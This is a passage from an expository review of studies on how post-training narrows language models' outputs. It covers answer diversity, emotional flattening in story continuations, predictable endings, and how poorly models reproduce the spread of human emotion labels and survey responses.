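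*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares models before and after post-training. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models give more varied outputs. Such a comparison can show that post-training as a whole reduces variety, but not which stage causes the loss.

### What repeated answers do to uncertainty estimates

One way to estimate how likely a model is to be wrong is to ask it the same question several times. If the answers disagree, the model is probably unsure. This method fails if post-training has made the model give the same answer every time, because a wrong answer then looks as certain as a right one.

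Liu measured this with AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the 40% of questions where Qwen's ten answers formed a single group, the sampling method could only score 0.5. Entropy computed from the token probabilities of a single answer scored 0.60 on the same questions, and it takes much less compute.

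Repetition is probably not the only reason that sampling does badly on TruthfulQA. Liu also grouped answers with NLI classifiers, and only 6% to 9% of questions had a single group. Uncertainty estimates based on these groups still scored between 0.50 and 0.51. The model evidently varied its answers on many questions, but the variation did not indicate which answers were wrong.

Majority voting also helps less after training, for a similar reason. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's score on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised the finished Think model's score only from 93% to 93.4%, partly because that score was already so high. Repeated sampling is also of limited use for subjective questions. If an assistant is asked five times whether an email sounds angry and gives the same answer each time, that is not good evidence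 that other readers would agree.

### Is the loss mostly removed error?

A model loses some variety when it stops giving wrong answers, and that loss is no cause for concern. Karouzos and colleagues call it quality control. To separate it from real narrowing, they used six tasks whose answers a program can check, and measured SBERT distance first among all 16 replies to a prompt and then among only the correct ones. If variety falls as much among correct replies as among all replies, removed errors do not explain the loss.

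The last column below shows the fall in variety among correct replies divided by the fall among all replies. Both falls are measured from the base model to the finished Instruct model.

| Task | All replies | Correct replies only | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
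| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues themselves report 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval. Their figure of 38% for MBPP does not fit their own scores and may be the share due to removed errors. The structure of correct programs also points to real narrowing on MBPP. The average difference between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the finished Instruct model.

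The two extremes are less certain than they look. The Olmo 3 base model produced at least one correct program in 16 attempts on only 14% of HumanEval problems. The score for its correct programs therefore rests on a small and presumably easy set of problems, which may each have only one natural solution. IFEval checks only explicit constraints, such as a required format, so a dull or confused reply can still count as correct. Some of the 91% may therefore be the loss of poor replies that passed the check.

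There was also little variety to lose in mathematics, because even the base model's correct answers to a GSM8K problem amounted to only 1.7 effective answers. The narrower models could still solve these problems. With 16 attempts, every version of Olmo 3 solved between 94% and 97% of them.

Variety can also increase because answers get worse. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the finished Think model from writing out its reasoning, the variety of its summaries of Reddit posts doubled, from 0.16 to 0.32. The share of summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference summary fell from 38% to 13%.

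### Stories and condolences

No program can check whether a story is correct, so GPT-4.1-mini judged the stories instead. On WritingPrompts, the effective number of stories per prompt fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in the finished Think and Instruct models. The judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time. If the judge is right, an average of about 0.5 stories in each set of 16 from the base model would beat one from a finished model. By that standard, nearly all the lost variety was in stories that readers would not miss.

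That standard may be too strict. A base-model story with a better premise can still lose because it repeats itself or breaks off. The judge is also an aligned model, so it may favor the polished, familiar style that post-training produces. The win rate therefore shows that post-training improved the typical story, but not that the ideas it removed were bad.

A study by Shypula and colleagues gives some support to the view that variety can survive among good answers. According to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues, the study found that preference-tuned models keep more variety than others when only high-quality outputs are counted. Suppose a base model produces ten different replies, two of them usable, and an aligned model produces four different replies, all usable. The aligned model has less variety overall but gives the user more usable replies to choose from.

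A related objection is that one answer from an aligned model may contain what a base model would spread over several. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett, 2025) is associated with this argument. "Distributional" pluralism means that different replies express different views, in proportion to how common those views are. "Overton" pluralism means that a single reply sets out the range of reasonable views. For example, a base model might answer "I failed my exam" with sympathy in one reply, a question in another and a plan for the resit in a third. If an aligned model includes all three in every reply, its replies will be nearly identical, but the user will lose no content.

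SBERT distance between whole replies cannot rule this out, because it does not measure how much each reply contains. A fairer test would split replies into separate points and compare the number in one aligned reply with the number in several base-model replies. Wright and colleagues counted claims in a similar way but did not test base models.

The argument is strongest for factual and practical questions, where a longer answer can cover more ground. It is weaker for emotional tasks, because one reply cannot be both brief and thorough, or both open with a joke and leave it out. A story can mention several possible endings but usually has to choose one. Even on questions of opinion, a reply can refer to every view without explaining any of them, as in text-davinci-002's answer that it was up to people to decide whether bugs are real.

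### Which stage is responsible?

The stage at which variety is lost depends mainly on the SFT data. When a few models wrote the examples, as in the Think line of Olmo 3, SFT removed most of the variety and later stages changed little. When the examples came from more sources, more variety survived SFT, and DPO removed a larger share of it. RLVR usually made little difference, but there were exceptions, such as GSM8K, where it removed 37 points in the Instruct line. Both lines ended with a similar level of variety. Broader SFT data may therefore only delay the loss unless developers also change the later stages.

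Most of this evidence does not involve RLHF in the strict sense, which is one reason the claim "RLHF causes mode collapse" is too simple. Olmo 3, OLMo 2, Zephyr and Tülu 3 were all trained with DPO, and some then with RLVR. Only Kirk and colleagues isolated the effect of reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human choices, and they found a clear loss of variety on just one task, summarization.

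Some of the loss measured at SFT may come from the preference tuning of other models, because aligned models often write the SFT examples. Developers trained Olmo 3 partly on answers from GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which had already been through their own post-training. If preference tuning had narrowed those models' answers, Olmo 3 could have learned the same narrowness by imitating them, and it would then appear in the measurements as a loss at SFT.

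The experiments by Kirk and colleagues fit this explanation. For summarization, people wrote the SFT examples, and the variety of the SFT model's wording was close to the maximum EAD score. RLHF then reduced that variety substantially. For general instructions, the SFT examples came from text-davinci-003, which could be why RLHF made no meaningful difference to variety there, although answer length could also explain it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on human answers and another on model-written answers to the same prompts, then apply identical preference tuning to both.

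## Does fine-tuning mute emotion in what models write?

The diversity scores in the previous section measure how much stories differ, but not which emotions they contain. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the emotions directly. They gave a model the opening of a story by a human author, had it write the rest, and compared its text with the author's.

The researchers used 3,023 professionally edited stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from Tell Me a Story (a collection by 28 recruited writers who worked from prompts in workshops) and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post fiction. They cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Four snapshots of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model (the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR) wrote five continuations from each cut. A classifier gave every sentence one of 28 emotion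 labels, which the researchers grouped into families. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. "Surprise and curiosity" also includes confusion and realization.

The table shows the percentage of sentences in each family for the *New Yorker* stories, leaving out a small group of other emotions.

| Emotion | Authors | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
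| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as human writers did, and the finished model wrote less than half as much as the human writers. Neutral sentences went from well below the human level to well above it, so post-training overshot that level in both cases. In percentage points, only neutral sentences ended farther from the human level than they began, and only slightly (15.5 points away at the start, 16.4 at the end), although Li and colleagues say the same of conflict and surprise. Conflict began 26.7 points too high and ended 12.3 points too low.

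The loss also affects only some emotions. After SFT, sadness, fear and warmth stayed within about 2.5 points of the authors' levels, and the finished model wrote slightly more sadness and fear than the authors did. Its writing lacked anger, disgust, surprise and curiosity. The researchers had chosen to examine conflict and surprise in advance because narrative theories describe them as sources of tension, so the missing emotions may be ones that a plot particularly needs.

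Different training stages reduced different emotions. Conflict was already below the human level after SFT. Surprise and curiosity were still above it, then fell by almost half during DPO. RLVR changed little.

### How emotional was the base model?

The base model's writing may have scored as more emotional partly because its sentences were longer. In the *New Yorker* continuations, they averaged about 41 words, compared with about 16 for the authors and 15 for the finished model. The classifier gives each sentence a single label, and a longer sentence has more room for something emotional, so it is probably less likely to be labeled neutral.

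The other two sources fit this explanation. The base model's sentences averaged about 29 words on Tell Me a Story and 23 on StoryStar, and its combined excess of conflict and surprise was 18 and 10 points, compared with 38 on *The New Yorker*. For conflict alone, it was within about a point of the authors on both sources. The sampling temperature of 1.2 may also have lengthened the sentences, since it is close to the 1.3 at which Nik Khah and Bahreini found that some stories stopped making sense.

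The comparison between the finished model and the authors is more reliable because their sentences are similar in length. It is therefore fairly clear that the finished model's writing has less conflict and surprise than the authors' writing, but less clear that the model's writing started with so much more.

The difference in prompt format explains only a little of the change. The base model received the bare story, while the later versions received a request to continue it. When the researchers added the same request to the base model's prompt in plain text, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79% to 69%, compared with 37% after SFT.

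### Differences between kinds of fiction

The comparison between the three sources is better evidence of a loss of spread than the fall in average conflict, because an average can fall without mode collapse. This table gives the combined percentage of conflict and surprise, which the researchers call "affective charge".

| Source | Authors | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 41.0 | 79.2 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
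| Tell Me a Story | 26.5 | 44.9 | 24.3 | 20.3 | 19.5 |
| StoryStar | 23.2 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 | 17.3 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | 17.8 | 45.8 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The human-written stories differ by 17.8 points between the most and least emotionally charged sources, while the finished model's continuations differ by only 3.3. After SFT, the model's gap was still about two-thirds of the human one, so DPO nearly closed it. In the smaller Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues tested, by contrast, SFT removed most of the variety in what stories were about. A model could well lose variety of plot at one stage and sensitivity to emotional tone at another.

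The post-trained versions were explicitly asked to keep the tone, style and voice of the story so far, but they did not match its tone. The flatness therefore goes beyond the default collapse that Dierking and colleagues describe. A direct request for an angry scene might still have worked, but the experiment did not include one.

Comparing the five continuations of each opening tests mode collapse more directly. Li and colleagues did this for style and found that variance among the five fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT, 37% after DPO and 43% after RLVR. They did not do this for emotion, so it remains unknown whether the finished model would end the same story angrily once and sadly the next time.

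### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

The researchers repeated the test on the base and aligned versions of three other models. Each cell below shows the change in affective charge, with the authors' level in brackets. That level varies between rows because not every model continued every story.

| Model | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 → 38.9 (41.0) | 43.8 → 29.1 (25.4) | 30.0 → 28.6 (22.6) |
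| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 → 35.3 (37.2) | 58.4 → 55.9 (25.4) | 57.2 → 55.8 (22.6) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.1 → 32.8 (33.1) | 48.0 → 27.9 (25.4) | 46.9 → 24.9 (22.6) |

Affective charge fell in all nine comparisons, so other models changed in the same direction as Olmo, but the overshoot is mostly specific to Olmo. On *The New Yorker*, the three aligned models ended within about two points of the authors, and on the other sources all three stayed above the authors. Aligned Llama wrote more than twice as much conflict and surprise as the StoryStar authors.

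The convergence between sources is also weaker. Aligned Qwen's continuations differed by 10.3 points across the three sources, compared with 18.4 for the authors, and Gemma's by 7.9 compared with 10.5. Llama's differed by more than the authors' did, but in the wrong direction, with the least emotional charge on *The New Yorker*. It is therefore reasonable to generalize from these four families that fine-tuning makes a model's fiction less emotional than the base model's, but only Olmo 3's became less emotional than people's.

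### Could this be good editing?

Li and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that training improves the prose as a good editor would, by cutting excess emotion and smoothing erratic writing. Training went past the human level, and the finished model ended up farthest from *The New Yorker*, which is professionally edited. The model's affective charge was 20 points below that of the magazine's writers, but only about 6 or 7 points below that of the writers in the other two sources.

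The second reply is persuasive for Olmo 3 but not for Qwen or Gemma, whose aligned versions came very close to the magazine's writers on this measure, as the editing explanation would predict. The researchers did not ask readers to rate the continuations and make no claim about their quality, so it is unclear whether a story with fewer angry sentences is duller or just quieter.

### How models show emotion

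The classifier is another source of doubt. On human-written literary sentences it had not seen, it chose the right group out of four (conflict, surprise, neutral and everything else) 66% of the time, and it found only about half of the conflict and surprise sentences. These scores were measured against labels from GPT-5.5, which agreed moderately well with human annotators. Li and colleagues argue that such errors affect human and model text alike, and so can only make a real gap look smaller. In their simulation, a true gap of 20 points was measured as about 10.

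That argument assumes that models and people express emotion in the same way, which may be wrong. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with stories on similar premises by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about each story. According to its answers, 81% of the models' stories conveyed emotion mainly through physical sensations and bodily metaphors, such as a tight chest or cold sweat, compared with 38% of the human ones. Only 8% of the models' stories named emotions outright, as in "felt afraid", compared with 29% of the human ones.

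If the classifier recognizes "he was furious" more easily than a clenched jaw, it would miss more emotion in model text than in human text, and some of the apparent muting would be measurement error. StoryScope did not include Olmo 3, so this is only a possibility. Human annotators could check it by labeling a sample of Olmo's sentences. The StoryScope result also suggests a narrowing that counts of emotions would miss, since a story can contain a lot of emotion and still express nearly all of it through the body.

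The cause of the muting is also unknown, and Li and colleagues did not examine the training data in enough detail to identify it. They suggest that raters may reward conventional stories, or that the practical prose in SFT examples may carry over into fiction. Safety data could also be a cause, since a model that avoids hostile language would write fewer angry scenes and weaker villains.

### Reviews by invented customers

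An earlier paper, *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), found a clearer loss of emotional range. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 each invented customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. A program called VADER scored each review's sentiment from −1 to +1. The base model's reviews ranged from −0.75 to +0.97 and were mostly positive, while the chat model's were almost all close to +1. The average rose and the spread shrank because dissatisfied customers had disappeared from the chat model's reviews.

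These scores may overstate the narrowing, because the chat model's reviews were considerably longer. VADER adds up the emotional words in a text before fitting the total into its scale, so a long review with many mildly positive words can score close to +1.

The chat model's customers were also less varied. They covered only six of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, while the base model's customers covered all sixteen, and the chat model reused a few first names, such as Emily and Samantha. In another test, Mohammadi had both models continue the words "Grace Hopper was". The chat model's answers formed four clusters. When Mohammadi altered one answer to include "She was not", the model soon returned to its usual biography, much as text-davinci-002 had done when janus rewrote its replies. Mohammadi attributes all of this to RLHF, but Llama 2's chat version had also gone through SFT,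 and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes a similar tendency in personas written by models. The more detail a model added to a persona, the more positive the text became. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, and words for hardship were absent.

### Happy endings

Several studies have found that finished models also favor positive plots. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) sorted stories by the rise and fall of the main character's fortunes. Two shapes that traditionally end badly, a gradual fall and a fall after a temporary recovery, made up 23.9% of human stories but only 3.0% of GPT-4's. In more than half of GPT-4's stories, the character gets into trouble and then out of it, which is also the most popular shape among people. GPT-4's plots were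 therefore less varied as well as happier. The paper suggests RLHF as a possible cause, but comparing GPT-4 with people cannot test that.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Most had the same plot, in which someone in a small town, often just back from the city, solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition or organizing a community event. The stories toned down real conflicts and contained almost no romance. Rettberg and Wigers point out that Hallmark films were very uniform before AI, and suggest that a model trained on such material would reproduce its plots. If so, some of the cheerfulness could come from pre-training. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that relationships between characters were more positive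 in models' science fiction stories than in human ones.

More recent models can write bleak stories. Russell and colleagues classed the settings of 88% of Gemini 3 Flash's stories as bleak and oppressive. But all five models tended towards neat resolutions. Their stories ended in understanding or acceptance more often than the human stories (47% against 27%) and had morally ambivalent protagonists less often (38% against 59%). Events escalated less in Claude's stories than in those by any other model or the human authors. A sad story that ends in acceptance would have a negative sentiment score for much of its length, so measures of positivity alone could miss the tendency towards neat resolutions.

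The difference in tone nearly disappears when a person and a model take turns writing. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) reports an average sentiment of −0.089 for people's turns and 0.004 for the model's, with a standard deviation of about 0.40 for both. The model was therefore slightly more positive but just as varied. The model's sentiment also followed the person's more closely than the person's followed the model's. A human partner may supply the emotional variety that a model does not produce alone.

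### Tension

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures tension by how hard a story's ending is to guess. Starting a tenth of the way into each story, one model wrote 100 possible endings after every sentence, and another judged how many matched the actual ending. The score is the share that did not match. "Late score" in the table covers only the last fifth of each story.

| Stories | Average score | Late score |
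|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| StoryStar | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 |

Near the end of a *New Yorker* story, about 61% of the guesses were still wrong, compared with 22% for the models' stories. The models' average is only slightly below that of the amateur writers on StoryStar, so most of the difference appears late in the stories. Scores also dropped faster after a peak in the models' stories, which suggests that these stories answer a question soon after raising it.

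A story that is predictable to a model can still be tense for a reader. Assistants tend to produce similar ideas, so the model that guessed the endings may have been unusually good at predicting other models' stories. In the human check, five expert readers rated six stories, all written by models, and their ratings correlated with the scores at 0.66. With only six stories, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

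Automated quality ratings do not seem to capture this weakness. On a widely used creative-writing benchmark, a Claude model scored GPT-5.2's stories at 83.8 out of 100 and the *New Yorker* stories at 78.6. None of the benchmark's 22 criteria concerns tension. This is another reason to be cautious about the judge model that preferred stories from the post-trained Olmo 3 to those from its base model about 97% of the time.

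Low tension is partly a default that planning can change. When Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 first plan what each scene should reveal and withhold, its late tension score rose from 0.14 to 0.34, still far below that of *The New Yorker*.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tested 28 models and found that human stories were less predictable than the models' continuations. The gap was wider for instruction-tuned and reasoning models than for their base versions, and wider in creative writing than in functional text, where predictability does less harm.

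To measure how evenly a story moves from one topic to the next, Li and colleagues calculated how much the distance in meaning between neighboring sentences varies. This variation fell from 0.105 in the *New Yorker* authors' text to 0.096 in the base model's and 0.081 in the finished model's. The average distance did not fall, so the finished model's sentences were as far apart in meaning but more evenly spaced. In one human story, a snorkeler is wishing the moment could last forever when a bell calls everyone back to the boat for lunch. Given the same opening, the finished model had a shadow slide along the seabed and built suspense steadily from there. Its version is arguably more exciting, but it has no interruption like the bell.

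## Do models reproduce the spread of human emotional judgments?

A sarcastic Reddit comment can seem amused to one reader, annoyed to another and neutral to a third, and none of them has to be wrong. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of what Barbara Plank calls human label variation.

The study's main test used GoEmotions, a collection of 58,011 English Reddit comments. Three to five people labeled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". They all picked the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments, and no two shared a label for 6.3%. The researchers drew 2,000 comments, a quarter with unanimous labels and a quarter with no shared label, and asked four models to list every emotion in each one. Each model answered 40 times per comment, ten times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1.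 Repeating the procedure on a second dataset, EmoBank, brought the total to 640,000 responses.

To compare the answers, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Let p be the distribution of people's labels for a comment, q the distribution of the model's labels, and m the average of the two. Then

JSD(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m)

KL is the same divergence as in the RLHF penalty, here with logarithms to base 2. The JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. For the sarcastic comment, suppose the model always answers "annoyance". The average m then gives two-thirds to annoyance and one-sixth each to amusement and neutral. The two KL terms are 0.33 and 0.58, and the JSD is their average, 0.46.

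The table shows the average JSD for each model. The last column shows the correlation between people's uncertainty and the model's. RoBERTa is an older, much smaller model whose developer had trained it on the GoEmotions labels.

| Model | All comments | Unanimous comments | No shared label | Uncertainty correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
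| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | 0.47 |

The models' lack of variety explains only part of these distances. Annotators' labels had no spread on the unanimous comments, yet the four general models still scored between 0.31 and 0.56, so they must often have chosen a different emotion or added extra ones. For example, if every annotator chooses annoyance and a model always lists both annoyance and disapproval, the JSD is 0.31. RoBERTa did best on the unanimous comments, which suggests that its training mainly taught it which label people use in clear cases. Some of the 2,000 comments may also have been in its training data.

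The uncertainty correlation tests more directly whether models reproduce disagreement. For each comment, Inoshita and colleagues computed the entropy of people's labels and of the model's labels, then correlated the two. The correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 mean that a model's answers had only a weak tendency to vary more on comments that divided people. With so few annotators per comment, the human entropies are rough estimates, which lowers any correlation. The same problem applied to RoBERTa, but its correlation was 0.47.

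Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model slightly closer to the human distribution. Qwen improved most, from 0.55 to 0.45, and GPT-5.4-mini least, from 0.58 to 0.55.

### Which emotions models recognize

Agreement depended heavily on the emotion. This table shows how well the share of model responses naming each of six emotions tracked the share of people who chose it. Each range covers the four models.

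| Emotion | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.63 to 0.76 |
| Love | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Admiration | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| Approval | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Realization | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| Nervousness | 0.06 to 0.13 |

Grateful people tend to write "thank you", while someone nervous about a resit may never write "nervous". The researchers scored how openly each emotion shows in a text's wording by combining the similarity between the label and the texts with the share of texts that contain a word from an emotion dictionary. The score correlated at 0.51 with how well models did across the 28 categories, so wording is probably part of the reason models do better on some categories than others. The dictionary measure alone was not a significant predictor.

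Three of the models also overreported disapproval by 16 to 27 percentage points. Fine-tuning evidently does not stop a model from overestimating the hostility in other people's writing, even though it may make the model's own fiction less angry.

The researchers then tried to correct the models' answers without retraining them. Isotonic regression worked best for three of the models. It learns a curve for each emotion that converts the model's rate into the rate typical of people. For example, if a model reports disapproval in 60% of its answers to comments where 25% of people see it, the curve lowers 60% to 25%. The curve never falls as the model's rate rises, so it changes the rates but keeps their order. This method reduced the JSD by 14% for Llama and by 12% for GPT and Claude, but raised Qwen's from 0.45 to 0.47. Even the best corrected score was far above RoBERTa's 0.30, and the method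 needs human labels to learn from.

Qwen's low JSD is a little misleading because a model can score well by avoiding extreme answers, as the results on EmoBank show. In that dataset, people rated sentences from 1 to 5 on how pleasant, how excited and how in control they made the reader feel. Qwen had the smallest average error of the four models but the weakest correlation with people's ratings on all three scales. Its ratings clustered around the middle, with a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.34 across sentences, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people.

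All four models are small or inexpensive, and the prompt asked which emotions a text expressed, not how people would disagree about it. Results might be better with larger models or a different question.

### How people and models size up a situation

People disagree about events as well as texts. "Cognitive appraisal" is psychologists' term for how someone evaluates a situation, including how pleasant it is and who is responsible for it. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a breakup. Someone who feels they caused it may feel guilty, someone who finds it unfair may be angry, and someone leaving a toxic relationship may be relieved.

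The paper compared models with five human raters on 1,200 short descriptions of everyday events, each with 21 appraisal questions. It concludes that models capture the average rating but not the variance, though the detailed results are less clear-cut. Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the models that only received a prompt, missed the raters' average by 0.85 points, about a third less than a simple majority baseline. It missed their variance by 0.74, about a sixth less than the baseline's 0.88, so it was not especially accurate on either measure. The researchers had chosen the sampling temperature that best fitted the human ratings, so raising it would not have helped. A smaller model that they fine-tuned on human appraisal ratings came closer to the average, with an error of 0.67, but did worse on the variance, with an error of 0.84.

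Adding a personality and demographic profile to the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-7B's error in the variance from 0.82 to 0.76. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the variance error hardly changed and the error in the average grew.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), since revised with newer models, examines a different kind of variety, how much the same emotion differs from situation to situation. For example, guilt over forgetting a birthday may involve little effort and a lot of personal responsibility, while guilt over leaving a sick relative may involve a lot of both. The study used 270 scenarios covering 15 emotions. The instructions for each were to imagine a recent event that involved feeling a named emotion, then rate it on 17 appraisal questions from 1 to 11. Seventy-two people in the United States rated 30 scenarios each, and eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7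 Flash, rated all 270.

Each scenario becomes a point with 17 coordinates, and each emotion becomes a cloud of points. The researchers measured how far apart the clouds were and how much two random halves of the same cloud differed. Every model's clouds were tighter and farther apart than people's, so a simple classifier could identify the emotion much more accurately from a model's ratings (F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, of 0.63 to 0.80) than from people's (0.26). Ratings from different companies' models also agreed with one another more than ratings from random groups of people did.

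Much of the spread in human ratings seems to reflect real differences between people rather than careless rating. Raters agreed only modestly with each other, but individual differences were fairly stable. How a person's ratings deviated from other people's in one half of their scenarios correlated at 0.66 with how they deviated in the other half. The paper also reports checks for sampling noise.

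The models' pattern was hard to change with prompts. Removing the name of the emotion spread the ratings out somewhat, though they stayed more tightly clustered than people's. Giving the models different nationalities made almost no difference. Personality descriptions spread the ratings out more, but the descriptions with the largest effect also moved the ratings away from what people report.

### Can reasoning help a model predict disagreement?

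Researchers can estimate how people will split on a judgment by asking a model to predict the split or by sampling the model's own answers repeatedly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using hate speech, preferences between chatbot replies and three emotion tasks based on GoEmotions. Asking for the percentage of annotators who would say yes matched the human split more closely in more than 90% of comparisons. Sampling was better only at finding the majority label.

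They then tested whether reasoning before answering helps a model. Ordinary chat models answered either directly or after chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning first. The researchers also tested reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which they treat as products of RLVR. The table shows the average error in the predicted share of annotators, for comments on which people were closely divided. ModernBERT is a small model the researchers trained on the human labels.

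| Emotions in the comment | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Reasoning model | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Negative | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguous | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The minority made up between a third and half of the annotators for each of these comments, so a program that always answered "50%" would be off by at most 17 percentage points. The language models' average error was larger. They had no information indicating that every comment was contested, but the comparison shows how often they predicted a consensus that did not exist.

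Ni and colleagues conclude that RLVR-style reasoning makes models worse at predicting disagreement. Across all their tasks, the reasoning models won only 18% of comparisons on closely divided items. The emotion results above support a weaker claim. For positive and negative emotions, the reasoning models did worse than chain of thought but slightly better than direct answers. When the prompt included worked examples, they did worse than both. The smaller reasoning models were also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of RLVR.

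The researchers read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary one disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's response took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer could encourage this tendency. Increasing model size improved predictions of majority labels more than predictions of disagreement, and on a random sample of comments, larger models were worse at predicting disagreement about negative emotions.

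### Feeling thermometers

A feeling thermometer asks how warmly someone feels toward a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) wrote a persona for each of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, with details such as age, race, income and party. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered the thermometer questions 30 times as each persona.

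Every simulated average fell within a standard deviation of the human average, but the spread was too small, especially for feelings about racial and religious groups. The personas were also too partisan. For example, simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

The researchers calculated how many people a survey would need to detect a rise since 2012 in the gap between partisans' feelings about their own party and the other one. The standard deviation of this gap was 31.4 points among real people and 16.1 among the simulated personas, which also exaggerated the rise. A researcher who relied on the simulated data would therefore recruit 33 people for a study that needs about 300. Results also changed between April and July 2023, when the underlying model changed.

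That model is old, but newer work with other survey questions has found much the same thing. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found plausible averages but collapsed variance. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) generated respondents with GPT, Gemini and Grok at three temperatures. Changing the temperature moved the averages by at most about 0.02 points on a four-point scale and changed the standard deviations only modestly.

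As with emotion labels, models do better when asked to describe the spread than when asked to simulate individual answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions using 100 personas. 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the human results. When the model estimated the percentages in a single reply, the figure was 22%.

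They also asked the same persona the same question 50 times, and in 57% of cases it gave the same answer every time. A real person would probably repeat themselves too, so this is a fault only when a persona made of six demographic facts stands in for the many people who share them.

### Why repeated samples are not a population

Suppose ten people read the sarcastic comment. Five always judge it amused, and five always judge it annoyed. A model that answers "amused" half the time produces the same 50–50 split, but its split doesn't come from stable differences between readers. If everyone answers twice, each person repeats their answer, while the model's two answers match only half the time.

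Statisticians divide variance into these two parts:

Total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's averages

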